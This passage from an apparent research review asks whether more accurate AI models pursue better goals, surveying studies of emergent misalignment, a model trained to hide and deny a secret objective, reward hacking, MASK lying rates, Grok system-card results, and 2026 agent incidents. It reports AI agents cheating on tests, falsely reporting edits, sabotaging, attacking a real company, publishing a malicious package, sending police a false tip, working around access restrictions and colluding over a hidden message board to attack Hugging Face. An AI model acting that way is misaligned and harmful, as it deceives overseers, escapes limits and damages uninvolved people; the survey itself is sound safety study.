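Ministral-3-14B lost enough ability that some of its misbehaviour may have been plain error. But Llama-3.3-70B lost less than two points, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B gained slightly, and all three misbehaved much more often. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained copies on the same prompts with good answers. Those copies showed almost no shift, so the change came from the bad answers, not from fine-tuning in general.

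The ability tests can't establish that training left all of a model's knowledge intact. Most of the models gave incoherent answers more often after training. Domingues and colleagues left those answers out of the misbehaviour rates, so they measured some models on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers. Most of the models also made more false statements, which could mean that they had lost knowledge or that their answers no longer reflected it.

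*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives evidence that a model can stop reporting what it still knows. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on the MASK honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Shifting the fine-tuned model's internal activity in a direction linked to honesty in the original model taught it no new facts, but raised its honesty score to 79.4%, higher than before the fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2%.

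### How robust the effect is

Attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o. They then trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two runs for each model. Only the two largest instruction-following models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs. Three more became misaligned in one.

The choice of bad examples seems to explain part of the disagreement with Domingues and colleagues, who found the effect in much smaller models. In their experiments too, models trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the original eight questions. Training on bad advice produces misaligned answers more often. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to questions on other subjects 26.8%, 34.5% and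 27.3% of the time, out of 1,344 answers each.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training, which came close to the ideal test. After 8 of 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code in one run and all of it in the other, with no significant misalignment, but by the end of training it was clearly misaligned. The early and late copies were about equally good at the task but behaved very differently outside it. Across the seven cases of misalignment they found, stopping training early enough to avoid it preserved 93% of the skill on average.

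They conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining and that developers can avoid it by stopping sooner or training more gently. Even so, a single counterexample refutes the idea that accuracy guarantees benign goals, so the idea fails even though one model, Qwen3.8-27B, showed no effect. That may be because the fine-tuning method adjusted only some parts of the model's unusual design.

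Superficial features of the data can also distort these experiments. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a misaligned model that seemed to recover after seeing only 40 examples of good financial advice, and then to resist a second round of bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the lengths were similar, the quick recovery largely disappeared and the model could be misaligned again. A model whose behavior depends so much on the form of its training data may not have anything as stable as a goal.

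Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticize this kind of research more broadly, arguing that vague concepts and too few causal interventions lead researchers to read too much into what models do. A model that writes about enslaving humanity may be pursuing that aim, or it may be continuing in the voice of a villain. If the model is given tools and acts out that role, the difference may not matter much to the people it harms, but it would affect which remedy is likely to work.

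### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a language model an objective and challenged other researchers to discover it. The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), Marks and colleagues first taught the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that a recipe scores higher if it contains chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. They then trained the model to hide what it was doing.

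*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an open version built on Llama-3.3-70B. The model exploits the supposed preferences whenever it can, and further training ensured that it never admits this when asked directly. Because the preferences are fictional, an outsider can't recognise the exploitation from the answers alone. Comparing the model's word probabilities with those of another version works better, and the technique's developers found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

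This exercise is a poor test of whether goals can vary while knowledge stays fixed, because the training changed both. Correcting the model's false beliefs would stop it from adding chocolate to a fish stew, but if it is trying to score well, it would then look for the preferences that reward models actually have. The exercise is better evidence about honesty, because it shows that a model can act on a belief consistently and deny doing so.

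### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

A model can learn to misbehave without being shown examples of malice. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by passing the tests without solving the problem. The models also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, although they had not been trained to do anything worse than cheat.

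In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and told it about two ways to cheat. It could end the program before any test ran, or recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers. They rewarded the model for passing, and in the runs where it learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time.

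They then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by falsely claiming that a human colleague had broken the law. In another, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. They combined these results with scores from 101 other scenarios into a single measure of misalignment from 0 to 1. The five runs that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than the runs that had not.

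A small change to the instructions almost removed the effect. Some models trained with a prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable in this case. They learned to cheat too, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that never cheated. Both groups had learned the same tricks, so knowing how to cheat can't explain why only one of them became broadly misaligned. (Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also reproduced some of the misalignment, but found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.)

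Someone who thinks beliefs shape goals could cite this result as support. With information in the prompt about what cheating meant, the model stayed comparatively harmless. Perhaps a model that already believed cheating was acceptable would need no prompt.

Jose and Stastny tested this by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described cheating favourably and defended this view in debates and when prompted to doubt it. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in every run without the documents. With four runs in one group and five in the other, the probability that chance alone would separate them so completely is 0.008.

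The model's stated belief was therefore a poor predictor of how further training would change the model. Documents did have an effect in another experiment, where they linked cheating to judging actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, models trained on those documents more often gave consequences as their reasons. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model absorbs from human writing. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger set of documents might have worked better.

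The researchers also made it impossible for the models to succeed honestly and told them how to cheat, so the results don't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

### Teaching models the rules and the reasons for them

The best counterevidence comes from training models to reason about rules. The leading example is deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains, a capable reasoning model receives a request along with the relevant safety policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers then train either the same model or a different one to produce that reasoning and answer from the request alone.

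This kind of training seems to make models safer. *STAR-1* (2025) calls deliberative alignment effective and applies the same idea to eight categories of risk, with a written policy for each. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports that models that reason before answering generally follow written specifications better than models that don't. It also describes a method that reduced safety violations without retraining, by having the model consider the specification as it reasons about its answer.

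This experiment changed the model's information but not its disposition, and the model behaved better. Knowing the rules therefore helps a model that is already inclined to follow them. In deliberative alignment, knowledge and disposition change together, because every training example shows a model recalling a policy and then obeying it. Finding out which one matters requires a model that knows the rules but has had some training in breaking them.

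Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They studied a method in which developers train a model on many documents about how it should behave before teaching it to be an assistant. Anthropic researchers had found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its model should behave and why, improved conduct in new situations, and that some of the benefit survived later training. OpenAI researchers had found that such effects tended to disappear when a model was trained to reason, and they saw no clear improvement in realistic tests.

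The experiment takes place in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Baines and colleagues trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents that described a charter for sharing work fairly among qualified crews. They trained a second copy on documents that described choosing the cheapest crew. They then gave both copies 8,192 sample decisions in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest.

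When the two principles later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The principle each copy had read about determined how it interpreted the same ambiguous examples. This is good evidence that what a model learns can influence what it pursues, but the method worked as well for instilling greed as it did for instilling fairness.

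Baines and colleagues then repeated the experiment after changing 164 of the sample decisions (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The model trained on the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation, it showed about as much knowledge of the charter's clauses as before, and it stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the ideal test for a language model. The two versions were trained on the same documents and could describe the same rules, but a few dozen pages of examples had reversed their behavior. The stakes were imaginary, and choosing a cheap crew is far from catastrophic. The researchers also ran most versions only once. But they saw the same sensitivity in models of different sizes, and with up to a billion tokens (word fragments) of preparatory training.

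The charter had seven clauses, and the researchers sometimes left two of them out of the sample decisions. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. Knowing the rules therefore helped, but the model still broke them nearly half the time. The benefit was smaller when the documents only described the two clauses and gave no examples of an AI applying them.

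In a final variation, Baines and colleagues rewarded a different model for correct decisions instead of showing it sample answers. That model sometimes quoted the charter while reasoning, used it to narrow down the candidates, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. More study of the charter might help if it had forgotten, but a model that was ignoring the rules would need training to follow them.

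## Whether misbehaviour falls as models become more accurate

Researchers who train a model to misbehave can show that accuracy doesn't guarantee benign goals, but they can't show how commercial models usually behave. Accuracy might still make good conduct more likely, and one way to find out is to compare commercial models of differing accuracy.

### Honesty under pressure

The MASK benchmark scores honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 tests puts the model in a situation where a false answer about some fact would be convenient. In one, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers also ask about the mammoths in a neutral context and treat that answer as the model's belief.

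Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times and add two indirect questions if the fact is yes-or-no. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. A second language model turns each answer into a definite claim so that a program can compare the claims. An answer to the tourist that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

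They then ranked 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. Accuracy rose strongly with computation, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). Honesty, scored as the share of tests in which the model didn't lie, had a correlation of −0.60 with computation, so models trained with more computation tended to lie more.

Part of that decline arises because small models often have no consistent belief, and a model without one can't lie under this definition. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1% of tests, but it was openly honest in only 13.9%. Llama 3.3 70B lied in 44.9% and was openly honest in 24.7%. Among the tests where each model clearly did one or the other, the small model lied 49% of the time and the large one 65%. When Ren and colleagues left out the tests on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened. On a stricter score,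 which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, the correlation disappeared. The results therefore give no sign that larger models are more honest, but they are weaker evidence that size makes models dishonest than the original correlation suggests.

Models that know about the same amount can differ greatly in how often they lie. Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 2 were all about 72% accurate, but they lied in 28%, 54% and 63% of tests respectively. Ren and colleagues attribute such differences to developers' design decisions and fine-tuning. They also asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that preferred the honest outcomes more strongly tended to lie less. Telling Llama-2-7B to be honest raised its honesty score by about 12 points, though the instruction contained no new facts about the world.

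MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. Whether a model lies to the tourist for a zoo may not reveal whether it has secret plans of its own. Some of the situations are also artificial enough that a capable model might recognise them as tests.

### Which safety scores rise with ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had already made a broader comparison using older models. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of ability. They then calculated how closely the ranking by ability matched the ranking on each of many safety tests, with every test scored so that a higher number meant a safer model. Some of the results were:

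| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not giving users the answer they seem to want | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

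The more able models knew more about ethics, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The tests in the first two rows largely measure knowledge, so those results alone don't show that ability makes models safer. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they examined correlated strongly with general ability. They caution that nobody can reliably tell from a test's questions whether it will do so.

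Whether calibration improves with accuracy depends on how it is measured. Models' Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with their accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while the correlation for calibration error alone was only 0.20. The Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster tells cases apart, as on the hospital ward, so it improves when a model knows more. A company could therefore present a better Brier score as progress in calibration when its model had only learned more facts. The 0.20 correlation counts against the argument that a well-informed AI would be cautious, because the models that knew more were not much better at recognising the limits of their knowledge. Training base models to chat also made their calibration worse on average.

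### Abler agents with flawed rewards

These tests mostly record a model's statements. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how agents behave as they become more capable. They built nine flawed reward functions for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward, then scored them on the reward the designers intended.

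In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Suppose 19 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. If they slow to 25 so that another car can merge at that speed, the average is 25. If the other car stays on the slip road, the average across all 20 cars is 28.5, even though that car never completes its journey.

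For five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents did worse by the designers' real standard. In four of those cases, performance fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size, so a developer who tested only smaller agents would have had little warning. In most cases, the flawed reward was positively correlated with the real one, so a reward that tracks what people want fairly well isn't enough to prevent such failures. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the misbehaving agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector they tried did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

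Larger networks may be better at acting as well as at predicting, so most of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of knowledge. One that comes close uses the epidemic simulation, where the agent sets restrictions and sees test results but not the true number of infections. Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent a more accurate picture of infections. It scored about the same on its own reward and slightly worse on the true reward, which included the political cost of restrictions. The effect was small, but better information did not make the agent consider the political cost, which its own reward left out.

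Some of these failures are also debatable. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced a patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they assume the patient wants the cheapest treatment. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network. In the video game, larger agents rewarded for surviving without shooting generally did better on the real score because they were better pilots. Whether greater ability helped or hurt depended on what the flawed reward left out, as we would expect from the theory of proxy optimisation.

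### Consistent and inconsistent failures

An agent can exploit a flawed reward only if it pursues that reward consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether the failures of language models have that kind of consistency. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct result, and variance is how much its behaviour changes between attempts. A model that chooses the same wrong answer every time has high bias, and one that chooses a different wrong answer each time has high variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

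They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Long reasoning often indicates a hard question, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-median reasoning still had a larger share of error from variance, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

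On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones, but on the hardest questions the larger models were at least as incoherent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they could reliably achieve it.

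A model can become less erratic overall even as the incoherent share of its error rises. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from bias and 0.2 from variance. A larger model has an error of 0.2, with 0.05 from bias and 0.15 from variance. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 40% in the small model and 75% in the larger one, although the larger model has less bias and less variance.

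Pan and colleagues' results suggest that stronger agents will exploit flawed rewards more effectively, sometimes even when smaller versions behaved well. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of stronger models on long, difficult tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Both predictions can be right because they concern different situations. Hägele and colleagues believe that the goals in their own tasks were specified correctly. They worry that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, the resulting error will dominate as the model becomes more capable.

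Suppose a flawed objective contributes a fixed 0.10 to the squared bias, and the model has no other bias. If variance is 0.15, the total error is 0.25, and 40% of it is systematic. If a better model cuts variance to 0.01, the total error falls to 0.11, but 91% of it is now systematic and comes from competently pursuing the wrong objective.

The study is also limited as evidence about goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but it is probably mistaken about chemistry rather than pursuing an aim. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about AI risk, they had no correct answer to compare the replies with, so they could measure only how much the replies varied. That measure can't show whether the model consistently leaned towards harm.

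### From Grok 4 to Grok 4.20

The *Grok 4.20 System Card*, which xAI published in April 2026, is an unusually direct test case. Musk says that truth-seeking will make AI safe, and the card reports both calibration and misconduct for successive versions of his company's model. Lower figures are better in every row, at least by xAI's own reckoning:

| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.58 | 0.19 |
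| Dishonesty on a modified MASK | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Sabotage against users | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Sabotage against xAI | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Cooperation with misuse in chat | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Cooperation with misuse as an agent | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| The same, with an overriding system prompt | 0.16 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) encourages misuse. Grok 4.20 followed those instructions twice as often as Grok 4 did.

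In the first five rows, calibration improved greatly, and the model lied less and committed less sabotage. Greater accuracy may have improved its conduct, but xAI changed many things between the two versions, including the training data, so the improvements may have had other causes. For example, during training xAI used another language model to judge how serious any bad behaviour was, and reduced the reward accordingly. That penalty could have reduced lying and sabotage even if better calibration had no effect on them.

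Better obedience could explain several of the changes. xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may be more honest because it follows instructions better, and gives the same reason for its greater vulnerability to harmful system prompts. Obedience might also explain some of the fall in sabotage. The sabotage tests measure whether the model acts, without being asked, against people whose aims are highly unethical, such as someone deliberately flooding a village. A model that interferes less often than Grok 4 in such cases is more predictable, but it isn't obviously more benign, because interfering might protect the villagers.

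The calibration figure also doesn't measure how much more the model knew, because an overconfident model can improve it just by lowering its stated confidence. The figure is for single-agent mode. When several copies of the model worked together, the error was 0.26.

Grok 4.1, the version between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, complicates the trend. It cooperated with misuse in chat at a rate of 0.33, far above the other two, while its rate of sabotage against users was 0.22, almost the same as Grok 4's. Results also vary between tests of the same kind of behaviour. Grok 4.20 refused nearly all harmful requests in xAI's chat test, but its violation rate was 0.30 on AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a lower AgentHarm figure, an answer rate of 0.14, for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before it replies. The two cards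 use different names for the measure, so the figures may not be exactly comparable.

To isolate the effect of accuracy, xAI would need to train several copies of a model that differed only in how much they knew or how well calibrated they were. Every copy would need the same penalties for misconduct, the same training in following instructions and the same tests. Comparing released versions can't isolate the effect, however many there are, because xAI works on ability and conduct at the same time.

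The card also reports that xAI asked Grok what it would choose to do with no duties or constraints. The answers included modifying itself, increasing its own intelligence, propagating itself and exploring the universe. A model may give such answers because it was trained on science fiction, so they are poor evidence of what it would do. But they combine the curiosity Musk hopes for with some of the instrumental goals that worry his critics.

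### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI has also used MASK to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. In July 2025, it launched Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The following month, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set a limit: a model had to lie in fewer than half of the MASK tests. The same document acknowledges that making models larger may improve their accuracy without making them more honest.

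This was a lenient standard. MASK doesn't count an evasive answer as a lie, so a model could pass by lying in 49% of tests and evading the rest. Grok 4 lied in 43% of tests and so met the standard.

A week later, a new model exceeded the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a fast programming model that lied in 71.9% of the tests. xAI released it anyway, reasoning that it was less capable of causing harm than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. That may have been a sensible judgement about the risk, but the framework contained no exception for such cases. Grok 4 Fast, a general-purpose model, also exceeded the limit when it didn't reason before answering. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports a dishonesty rate of 63% in that mode and 47% when the model reasoned first.

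xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept the limit at one half. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither the limit nor any mention of MASK. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) instead promises to train models against deception and to test them with benchmarks that it doesn't name. The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by an overall judgement of the evidence. The new framework still describes xAI's mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking" AI, but it also states that, without countermeasures, high-risk scenarios become more likely as models become more capable.

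xAI did not stop testing for honesty. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, both include a test called MASK-Rectified. The new name suggests a revised set of questions, in which case scores on it may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Neither card has a section on calibration or sabotage, so the comparison between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 can't be continued on the same terms. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* already lists a further version, Grok 4.7.

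In the Grok 4.5 card, the model's low error rate on questions about the world didn't carry over to reports about its own work. When Grok 4.5 answered questions that asked for information, it made unsupported claims at a rate of 0.98%. In another test, it worked on programming tasks and then reported what it had done, and only 84% of its claims were fully true. The rest included claims of edits or fixes that it hadn't made. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59% on this test and GLM 5.2 scored 38%. The test compares claims with the final state of the files, not with what the model believes, so it can't distinguish a lie from a mistake.

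### What greater knowledge makes possible

Even if more accurate models misbehave no more often, each failure could do more damage. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored higher than Grok 4 on multiple-choice tests of knowledge that could help people make weapons or attack computers, with accuracy rising from 87% to 91% in biology, from 83% to 90% in chemistry and from 79% to 91% in cybersecurity. This agrees with *Safetywashing*, in which general ability and hazardous knowledge rose together in all three subjects.

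Models can act on their knowledge most directly in hacking, because they can do the work themselves. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of a set of hacking challenges without guidance, up from 43% for Grok 4. On a different test, of reproducing crashes and building working attacks for known software flaws, xAI reports 80.4% for Grok 4.5 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, both without their usual safeguards. Anthropic had restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but a less clear practical gain in discovering them. Defenders can use the same skills to repair software, so the net effect depends on who gets access and how quickly they act.

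*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. However, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Requiring an AI to state only what is true might therefore make it less persuasive. That is a point in favour of truthful systems, though the requirement would have to cover the model's statements as well as the accuracy of its internal knowledge.

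Models don't always become more manipulative as they become more capable. In a game where one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word, Grok 4.20 won 8% of the time, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI calls the game a particularly simple test.

In biology, there is a large gap between answering questions and helping someone in a laboratory. Grok 4.20 scored 54% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, compared with a human baseline of 22%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A chatbot can describe laboratory techniques, but carrying them out takes manual skill and practice. The trial was small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit,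 and it did not test newer models or people who already had the manual skills.

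## What incidents with deployed AI agents show

In 2026, AI companies reported incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' computers, submitted false information or cheated on their tasks. Most happened during tests or internal use, but many affected real people and companies. Unlike in some laboratory studies, nobody had tried to give these systems a harmful goal, so the incidents are evidence about the behaviour that ordinary commercial training produces.

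For each incident, we can ask whether the agent acted on a false belief, or understood the situation and acted against what people wanted. Better information would stop an agent that closes a town's water valve because it thinks the pipe is disused, but not one that already knows the pipe supplies the town.

To tell whether an agent was merely mistaken, investigators can read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, or question a copy of the agent partway through the task. But written reasoning may omit what influenced the model, and the model's answers can change with the wording of the question. Investigators can also correct the suspected false belief and run the model again from the same point, in which case an agent that was merely mistaken should stop the behavior.

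### Cheating that the model recognised

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that several of them cheated on programming and AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program. The model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that its program seemed to take almost no time.

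METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so a false belief may explain those cases. METR contrasts o3 with an older AI that exploited the scoring in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That system had no knowledge of how people meant the game to be played, so it couldn't have known it was cheating.

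Telling o3 what the designers wanted made little difference to how often it planned to cheat. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts and recorded how often the model's first response included a plan to cheat. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when METR asked for methods that the designer probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, that gap could easily be due to chance, so the request may not have increased cheating, but it clearly didn't prevent it. When METR told o3 that the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, it still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

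METR accepts that o3 might have seen the tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions were welcome. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. (People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.)

In another task, agents often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere they could access, and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as cheating, though it wasn't sure it should. A better-informed agent wouldn't have tried, but perhaps only because it would have known there was nothing to find.

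### A real company mistaken for a practice target

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from its tests of hacking ability. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network. Opus 4.7 attacked the company in four runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Anthropic later reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often.

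A mistaken assumption best explains this incident, and a more accurate model would have done less harm. But the model almost never questioned that assumption, which Anthropic calls reckless, and we would still want to know why.

An unreleased research model made a different mistake. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was working in a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack immediately when it realised its mistake. However, when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

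### Evidence that a model explained away

Anthropic is most concerned about the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that were checking new packages in isolation. One firm's system leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

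Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September after testing what the model could recognise. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only about 1% of the time.

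Anthropic then tried to correct the model's apparent belief. In reruns, it gave Mythos 5 stronger evidence that the systems were real just as the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model said the systems were or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model reliably abandoned its original route only when the evidence included a line explicitly placing the system on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

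This case gives a mixed answer to the diagnostic question. Mythos 5 seems to have stopped when it could no longer doubt that its target was real, so its beliefs mattered. But it could have recognised this much earlier, and its pursuit of the task seems to have affected how it read the evidence. Soon after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. By the time it published the package, that figure was close to zero.

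Better calibration might have stopped Mythos 5, but it often continued even after admitting that the systems might be real. The incident also raises a problem for the argument for well-informed AI, which assumes that good beliefs will improve an agent's aims. Aims can also distort beliefs, so an agent may be least accurate about the facts that should stop it.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious incidents. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

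On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia through a police form. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", though the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

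The tip did little damage. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. They heard about it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training.

The tip was false, because a language model can't have seen anyone in a Philadelphia street, but we can't tell from this what Haiku 4.5 understood. It may have treated the form as a practice exercise. If so, knowing that real detectives might read the tip could have stopped it. Researchers could test this by running the model again and telling it plainly that real detectives might read what it submits.

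Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This explanation fits the models that got past a fee better than it fits Haiku 4.5's false tip to the police. Haiku 4.5 had to invent a task, and it could have chosen one that didn't require lying.

### The attack on Hugging Face

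The largest of these incidents began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit particular software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its servers and began moving through its internal systems.

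OpenAI allowed two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to unsolvable tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as answers.

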